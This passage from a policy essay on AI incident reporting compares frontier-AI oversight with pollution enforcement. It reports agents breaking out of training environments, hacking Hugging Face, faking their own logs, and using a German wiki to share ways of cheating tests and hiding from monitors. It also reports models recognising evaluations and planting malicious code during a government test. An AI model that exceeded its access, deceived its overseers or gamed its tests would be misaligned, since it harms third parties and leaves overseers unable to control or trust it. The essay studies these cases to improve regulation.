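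The models could install software through one internal service, and they used flaws in it to get online. Agents working on separate tasks also used the service as a message board. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws.

The two companies' accounts, and a hearing in the state legislature, give this sequence:

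- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed the software service, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. It rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating.
- **10 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
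- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems.
- **19 and 20 July:** An alert at OpenAI led its security team to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **10 August:** A state official told legislators that OpenAI had not been obliged to report the attack.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General wrote in a later lawsuit that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face had already gone public and was reconstructing the attack from its own records. Someone was likely to trace the agents to OpenAI, so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that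 a developer would report an incident nobody else had noticed.

At the hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

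### Why none of the four categories clearly applied

The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in identical words, so they have the same gaps. Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the definition's four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

| Category | What the law requires | The Hugging Face breach | Another event that could go unreported |
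|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No injuries and limited damage | A cyberattack by a model that costs $900 million |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Death or injury as a result | No injuries | A foreign government steals a model and has not yet used it |
| Loss of control | Death or injury as a result | No injuries | A model copies itself to outside computers and stays there |
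| Deception of the developer | Deception to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed | A model hides its actions, but nobody can show that this raised the risk of catastrophe |

Arnold and Llerena point out that the public would usually know about events in the first three categories already.

A developer has to report under the fourth category only if all three of its parts apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because the models might just have used every available means to solve the task. The outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

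On the second part, KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill.

The third part is the hardest to satisfy. An attack that injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths, so a developer can plausibly deny that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Often nobody can tell whether it did without a thorough investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to know the answer before they report, even though reports are meant to help find it.

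A mandatory report would also have contained little. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It need not include how long the developer took to notice the event or whether there were earlier warnings. In this case, one came about seven weeks before the attack.

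The same section lets members of the public file reports, so Hugging Face could itself have told the state. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar gap. It would require reports of a model hiding its actions from monitoring unless this happened during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

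### The incident that stayed secret

OpenAI's agents had misused somebody else's computers before the Hugging Face attack. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* revealed on 4 September that agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From May, they made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

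Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Others said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one, and said the wiki episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face. It confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

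OpenAI had little reason to disclose the incident earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, found that no American law required it to. The website was largely dormant, and its moderator might never have worked out who was posting. The incident came to light because outside researchers went looking for signs of stray AI agents, which OpenAI may not have expected.

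On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It came with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. Reuters quoted Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who had counted 18 further undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July.

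Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models within days of OpenAI's July announcement, although no American law required it. Their managers may have thought disclosure was right, or they may have expected journalists to find out and preferred to report the break-ins themselves. The timing fits the second explanation, since the whole industry was under scrutiny by then, but does not rule out the first.

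### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's 21 August request to extend SB 53 was narrow. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the extension would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation only for behaviour that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

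This would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the wiki, because anyone could edit the site and the agents are not known to have taken anything confidential from it. It also would not clearly cover the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which involved no third party. In those break-ins, the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, which may be the better warning that a developer can't control its model.

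Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. He also found it a little funny that OpenAI now talked about its support for SB 53, given how it had behaved while the bill was pending. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether it could pass the changes in time. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed getting enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

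### The European duty

European law requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as Benton (2026) notes in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

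The attack on Hugging Face plausibly counts as a cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the wiki incident does not fit cleanly into either the code's security category or its harm category.

On 7 September, the European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, the European reporting duty gave the Commission information that American officials did not have, but if it arrived later, the information was already public.

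The Hugging Face breach was poorly reported. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Providers already had a duty to report in July, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August. Benifei wants the AI Office to get access to models and test them itself rather than rely on companies' reports.

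### How wide the threshold should be

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change what officials think about the risks, even if nobody was harmed. These would include model theft, loss of control, unexpected abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures.

One risk of mandatory incident reporting is that it could overwhelm officials. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 article that if a bank risks a fine for failing to report but faces no penalty for reporting too much, it reports almost everything, and the important cases become harder to find.

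There are so few frontier developers that the volume of reports would be much smaller. Even if ten developers each reported 80 events a year, about the number of losses of control that Bonta alleges at OpenAI, an office would receive 800 reports, or about three per working day. A dozen specialists could read those carefully, but an emergency agency without AI experts could not.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice about any event in a wide category, and full details only for the most serious events or when officials ask. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report, which would leave staff free to deal with a problem while it is happening.

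The other objection is that a reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, argued in a 1994 article on corporate crime that if a firm is liable for whatever its monitoring uncovers, monitoring more can increase its liability.

Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $2 million a year and saves it $8 million by catching models that cheat or damage its computers, for a net gain of $6 million. Now suppose the system would also uncover 20 reportable incidents, and each report costs $500,000 in legal work and lost goodwill. The developer would then lose $4 million by installing the system, so it doesn't. SB 53 creates this incentive not to monitor, because its 15-day reporting deadline runs from the date a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It later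 calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

A minimum duty to monitor would remove much of the problem, since a developer could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. OpenAI's August request included such a duty, but only for the narrow class of incidents it covered. The state could also make reporting less risky by promising not to base a fine on a prompt and honest report.

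American aviation combines broad reporting with protection for people who report. Since 1976, pilots have sent reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days. The programme receives more than 100,000 reports a year. It excludes accidents and crimes, and an AI version would need a similar exclusion so that developers could not escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

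### Whistleblowers as a second source

A regulator can also hear about an incident from someone inside the company. In the solvent example, reporting cost the factory $30,000 even without a fine, so it hid any spill with less than a 3% chance of discovery. If there is also a 10% chance that an employee will talk, hiding a spill costs more than $100,000 on average, so the factory reports it. The possibility of a whistleblower can therefore lead companies to report incidents even if no employee comes forward.

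SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as covering employees or contractors. An engineer who noticed strange traffic on a server would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Another California law protects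 any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, but it does not help much when the conduct is legal.

OpenAI had no duty to report the wiki incident, so an employee who told the Attorney General about it could not easily have claimed to be exposing a breach of SB 53. The employee would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The insiders who spoke to Reuters had even less protection, because SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the press. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

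Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people who work with AI providers report breaches anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected them from retaliation. Member states' courts enforce that protection, so it helps a researcher employed in San Francisco much less.

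### Paying people to report

Protection against retaliation at best leaves a whistleblower no worse off, and it often fails to do that. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In about four-fifths of the cases where an employee was named as the whistleblower, they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

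Some American laws pay people to take this risk. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays many health care bills, so the rewards often apply there. They may explain part of the gap, though health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

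Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. In a 2022 article, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to this programme with companies that already faced similar state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%, which is evidence that it deterred fraud rather than only producing more tips.

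Ships can pump oily waste into the sea at night, far from any inspector, so American courts may give up to half of the fine to people who report it. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on a Princess cruise ship found a pipe that bypassed the treatment equipment and told the British authorities. Princess agreed to pay a $40 million penalty in 2016, and a judge awarded the engineer $1 million.

Rewards also attract bad tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Critics worry that staff will go straight to the government without giving the company a chance to fix the problem, but the Commission has reported that most of the insiders it paid had raised their concerns internally first. Tips about AI might also contain security secrets, so an AI reward programme would need to pay only for reports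 sent through a secure government channel.

The fines in the American AI laws are too small to fund a large reward. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and thinks that reporting carries a 25% chance of two years without work. The expected loss is $500,000. A reward of 30% of California's maximum fine would be only $300,000, and the researcher would get it only if the state won. If a developer had $50 billion in turnover, 10% of the maximum European fine would be $150 million, but the EU's whistleblower tool pays no rewards.

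Money also would not help with incidents that employees see but don't understand, such as the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May.

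## Violations that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's agents edited a German website for months before outside researchers traced them. If the agents had exchanged the same messages on OpenAI's own computers, nobody outside the company would have found the messages. Observability is how easily outsiders can tell whether a firm broke a rule. Pollution regulators have an advantage that AI regulators often lack, because smoke and waste water leave the factory.

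### The argument from pollution to AI

The argument by analogy is short. Inspections, fines and publicity made polluting firms comply better. Frontier developers are also firms that can save money by breaking rules, so the same tools should work on them. The argument assumes that AI shares the features that made those tools work on pollution, and it needs at least five premises:

1. Someone outside the firm can measure the thing that the rule regulates.
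2. Behaviour under test resembles behaviour at other times.
3. There are many firms and repeated violations, so a regulator can estimate how often firms break the rules, and one sanction teaches others.
4. Harm builds up gradually enough for punishment after the fact to limit it.
5. The regulator can read the evidence without the firm's help.

Deterrence weakens when violations are less likely to be detected, which happens if outsiders have nothing to measure, if tests mislead them, or if only the firm can interpret its records. If there are few firms, nobody can estimate the probability of detection well. If the harm comes all at once, even a guaranteed penalty comes too late.

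### Polluters also hid violations

Pollution regulators could not rely on all of these premises either. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' violation notice, which listed the software's clues as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. The cars turned their pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

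The cars passed the official tests for about six years. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads and found that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* also credits independent analysis with exposing the software. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced that the company would plead guilty to three felonies over about 590,000 cars. The penalties came to roughly $7,300 a car, and a grand jury indicted six executives and employees.

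The Environmental Protection Agency sanctions counties that exceed the national limit on particulates. Many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days, on dates the agency publishes a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Because a six-day cycle falls on different days of the week over time, weekly patterns in traffic and industry cannot explain a difference between the two.

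Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap widened to more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been good. Zou found no gap at sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared at sites where the agency retired the monitor. Local governments were also 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day, which suggests that some of them helped to coordinate the reductions. The satellite passed only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., so it could have missed changes at other hours.

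At sea, illegal discharges are also harder to prove at night. Dutch coast guard aircraft can spot oil on the North Sea by radar at any hour, but after dark an observer on board cannot confirm the finding by eye, so a ship's owner can contest the evidence in court. Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, studied surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011 and found that illegal discharges rose suddenly after sunset. Sunset moves by hours over the year while a ship's daily routine does not, which let him separate evasion from habit. In an earlier version of the paper (2015), his conclusion was more cautious because the shift to night appeared only after 1999, when discharges had already fallen a lot, so it was small in absolute terms.

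The largest gap came from officials who reported on themselves. Until 2012, Chinese cities collected their own air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The government then connected the monitors to a network that sent the data in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a class of fine particles, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of about 100. Satellite measurements did not change, and the PM10 equipment stayed the same. The old reports had therefore left out about a third of the pollution.

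Greenstone and his colleagues examined 74 cities separately and found clear underreporting in 33, with worse underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result, which held under most changes to the method.

Hidden violations are therefore not unique to AI, which differs partly in degree. But in each of these cases, researchers or officials had a second way to measure the same exhaust, air or sea, using instruments in a moving car, a satellite, or a radar that worked at night. No such second measurement exists for many AI duties.

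### Models and safety work that stay inside the company

Outsiders can query a model once its developer has released it, so they can check some claims about how it behaves. They cannot do this with a model that only the company's staff use, which may write the company's code, run its experiments or help train its successor. California receives regular summaries of the risks that developers see in internal use, but it has no way to check the summaries.

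The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to recreate this setting from outside. It put models through 297 scenarios in which they played research agents inside AI companies and carried out whole tasks without human help. The scenarios show what a model might do, but they are not evidence of what any company's agents have done.

Safety work is even harder to see than internal use. If a developer neglects its safety tests, the model it releases looks the same to customers, whereas a paper mill discharges dirtier water when it neglects its treatment plant.

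Suppose two developers each build 100 models, and ten in each group have a dangerous flaw. The careful developer's tests find nine of the ten flawed models, and it reports no problem with the other 91. The careless developer's tests find only two, and it reports no problem with the other 98. An outsider reading the reports sees more clean results from the careless developer, but about 8% of the models it cleared are dangerous, compared with about 1% of those the careful developer cleared.

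Outsiders could tell the two developers apart only by looking at the effort behind the reports, such as how many staff worked on the tests, how long they had and how much computing power they used. The evidence on mills and power stations is of little use here, because regulators in those cases could judge the result and mostly ignore the effort.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models also behave differently when they appear to detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. UK AISI calls this evaluation awareness. Its best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to plant malicious code in a software project unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt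 caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an isolated case by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. They also read the models' written reasoning for signs that the models thought the responses to their commands were fake.

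| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Wrote that the responses to its commands were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% of runs | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
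| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising the test. The possibility that the task was a test of the model's conduct came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the newer models.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 4% of tests, and a regulator that relies on them will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five.

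GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fake, so its attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Its instructions still prohibited attacking those targets. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has noted that its surroundings are simulated.

Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable check. The researchers recreated the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when questioned directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run when they let it continue its task. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models tested also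 attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that cheated emissions tests, so prosecutors had documents to find and people to charge. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it. The Clean Air Act bans devices that defeat an emissions test, but a similar ban on test recognition would be hard to obey, because developers don't yet know how to reliably train it out of a model.

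### Few firms and sudden harm

Shimshack and Ward could measure the effect of fines because they had years of monthly reports from more than 200 mills. The frontier AI laws cover perhaps ten large developers. If each had a 20% chance of committing a serious violation in a given year, and a new enforcement policy halved that chance, the expected number of violations would fall from two a year to one. Random variation could easily hide a drop that small. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 20 years of records from before the policy and 20 years from after it to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

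A regulator could instead count smaller events inside each firm. Attorney General Bonta alleges dozens of losses of control at OpenAI alone, which would be enough to show whether the rate is rising or falling. But the count depends on how hard the company looks for incidents.

In a small industry, firms can still learn from a sanction against one of them, as paper mills did when other mills were fined. Every large AI developer will pay attention to California's case against OpenAI.

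Pollution usually does its damage over months or years. A mill that exceeds its limit in March can be fined in June and run its treatment plant properly from July, which prevents most of the harm it would have done. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, all the damage could occur before a court heard the case, and the developer might not have enough money to pay for it.

Regulators of nuclear power and chemical plants are therefore a better guide to AI's worst risks than regulators of paper mills. They know that a good record on small accidents can mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. An AI developer with few reported incidents could make the same mistake.

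Much of the misconduct that enforcers have alleged is less sudden. OpenAI's staff saw an agent misusing a message board about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If an enforcer had learned of it then, it could have acted before the attack, as a water regulator can act on a bad monthly reading.

### Evidence that only the company can explain

Any competent laboratory can analyse a sample of waste water. But evidence about an AI model is mostly text, such as logs, test results and the model's reasoning, and much of it makes sense only to someone who knows how the company built the model and the test.

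Järviniemi and colleagues had better access than most regulators could expect. They worked closely with Anthropic, read the models' full reasoning, and agreed on terms that let a few researchers on each side study the unredacted transcripts. They suspected that training had favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but called their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training. They also noted that they could not independently verify the reasoning they relied on, because it came from the models under investigation.

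Some pollution violations were also hard for outsiders to see. The New Source Review lawsuits depended on power companies' own construction records and took years. AI cases that depend on a company's internal records will probably be slow too.

### Access to unreleased models

The most direct way to restore outside measurement is to let a public body test models before release, including models the company uses only internally. UK AISI already tests some unreleased models with their developers' cooperation. The European Commission can demand access to models on the market, but its power over models still in testing is unclear.

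To keep a model from recognising a test, testers have to imitate the conditions in which the company uses it, so they need access to the model and also details of its use that only the company has. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often than with an older method.

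The main drawback of outside testing is that every tester with access to an unreleased model could leak it or lose it to a thief. Testers can also cause accidents, as when Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer during a government test with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. UK AISI has since strengthened its security and monitoring, and any regulator that tests hacking ability would need similar defences before it started.

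### Preserved logs

Zou could later study air quality in 2001 because a satellite had stored its readings. Logs could similarly let an investigator see how an AI model behaved when nobody was testing it.

Anthropic's experience shows the value of keeping logs. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its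 logs after six months, the January break-in would probably have stayed unknown.

A firm that keeps its own records can leave gaps in them. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 American air monitors stopped recording when local governments expected bad air. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on days with a pollution alert. The acid rain programme fills gaps in a company's records with estimates unfavourable to the company. A law on AI logs could similarly presume that a missing log would have shown a violation.

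A developer could keep its own logs and send the regulator only a digital fingerprint of each day's file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but an investigator could use it years later to confirm that the company had not altered the logs. It would not prove that the logs were complete to begin with.

Logs of ordinary use contain customers' private conversations and business secrets, so a large archive is a security risk. The logs also give prosecutors more evidence, so a developer might choose to keep them only briefly unless the law sets a minimum period.

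### Inspectors who work inside the company

Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors full time at American nuclear power stations, normally at least two at each site. The plant must give them the same immediate access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Resident inspectors would help most with evidence that only the company can explain. Someone who attended an AI developer's safety meetings for a year would learn which tests the staff took seriously and which they rushed. They could also see how internal models were used and how much work went into a clean report. Placing three inspectors at each of ten developers would take 30 people, not many fewer than the EU's AI Office has working on the safety of the most advanced models. People with the necessary technical skill could earn far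 more at the companies they inspected.

The greatest danger with inspectors who spend years among the staff they supervise is capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry's interests over the public's. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a liner less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had worked at the plant while the acid was leaking. The commission's inspector general found that the commission had let the plant postpone a shutdown largely to spare the owner the expense.

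Banks are a closer comparison, because their violations also show up mostly in records. The US regulator of national banks kept examiners permanently at Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In a 2017 review, the regulator admitted that its staff knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and did not follow them up properly.

Capture can also work through money. China assigned outside firms to run its cities' air monitors, and city governments could then buy other services from the same firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signed such a contract. AI inspectors would need to be barred from working for the developer for some years afterwards. The nuclear commission also limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. Rotation weakens their friendships with plant staff,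 but it also removes the inspectors who understand a company best.

A regulator could instead place resident inspectors only at firms that have broken the rules, as the Volkswagen plea agreement did when it required an independent monitor to oversee the company. This is Harrington's watch list with constant supervision as the penalty. It would be cheaper than placing inspectors everywhere, but it would not help find a firm's first violation.

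### Records of computing use

Computing is the part of AI development most like a factory's output, because it takes chips, buildings and large amounts of electricity. Outsiders can count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with what the company declares. A regulator could then check whether a developer had trained a large model without declaring it, and roughly how much computing it had used for safety tests.

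*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses an agreement between the United States and China in which each country declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. In the model, cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each side gains from cooperating. With Gan's baseline figures, that is 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, it could not begin. Gan chose the figures for illustration, and the model concerns rival governments, so the months mean little for a domestic regulator.

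The reason for the time limit does carry over. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster, and the other country has less time to respond. At that rate, a training run that takes 90 days on a company's computers today would take about 45 days in six months and 23 in a year. An inspector who checks every three months would catch the 90-day run, but the 23-day run could start and finish between visits.

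Computing records have narrower uses than measurements of waste water. They show how much computing a developer used, but a small training run can be more dangerous than a large one, especially as developers learn to use computing more efficiently. The records are also commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to guess when a developer will release its next model.

### Cheap automated checks

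According to Zou's study, sampling the air once every six days cost about $21,000 a year per site, and sampling daily cost about $41,000. Across roughly 600 sites, the six-day schedule saved the government about $12 million a year, but polluters could exploit the timetable. The agency would have had no reason to skip days if daily sampling had cost almost nothing.

AI could make it cheap to check whether AI companies follow safety rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators, with little human work. A regulator could then check every release and every week's logs, rather than only a sample as an inspector or auditor does. Continuous checks would also produce repeated measurements, which the industry otherwise lacks because it is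 so small.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, focus mainly on the cost to firms. They cite estimates that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with California's privacy law and that quality rules add 41% to the cost of steel in nuclear plants. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work below a set price. This would protect small companies, which are less able than large ones to afford the paperwork.

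A trigger also delays the rule, possibly until after the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Developers that dislike the rule would have a reason not to build the tools that activate it, unless somebody else built them. Laws could avoid this by using triggers for expensive paperwork and applying cheap duties, such as keeping logs, immediately.

Automated checks also depend on how good the checker is. Anthropic's first search for break-ins used an AI agent and missed a whole set of transcripts, and METR warned that the AI analysis in its OpenAI inquiry probably contained errors. If a developer's own model does the checking, it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. A regulator could run a second system from another company on a random sample, much as Gujarat repeated a fifth of its auditors' readings.

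### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release lets a regulator act before sudden harm occurs, because a developer may not sell a model until the regulator has accepted its evidence of safety. It also reverses the burden of proof. Under California's law, an attorney general has to prove that a developer broke a promise, but under an approval system the regulator can refuse a model until the developer has shown that it kept its promise.

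Volkswagen's case shows how strong regulators' position is when they can withhold approval. The company spent more than a year offering technical excuses for its cars' emissions. It admitted cheating in September 2015, when regulators would not certify its 2016 diesel cars without an explanation. Yet those regulators had approved every earlier model with the cheating software, because the cars passed the test. An AI developer whose model recognises tests could likewise get an approval that means very little.

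Review would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a finding that the US government took an average of 1,675 days, about four and a half years, to complete an environmental impact statement for a major project. In 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in about seven months. A developer that loses $500 million for each month a new model is late would lose about that much to a 30-day review, and the public would wait longer for any benefits from the model. Fixed deadlines and exemptions for minor updates would help, although companies would then argue about which updates were minor.

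Regulators under pressure to decide quickly may also rely on the companies they supervise. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashes killed 346 people within two years. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator about the software involved in the crashes.

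A rule that requires approval before release also does not cover a model that its developer never releases. A developer waiting for approval could keep using the model to write code and run experiments, so a law would have to require approval before internal use as well. That would involve officials in everyday research, where a company may train and discard many versions of a model in a month. A narrower rule could apply only when a company gives a model internet access or lets it work unsupervised for long periods, the conditions under which the 2026 escapes happened.
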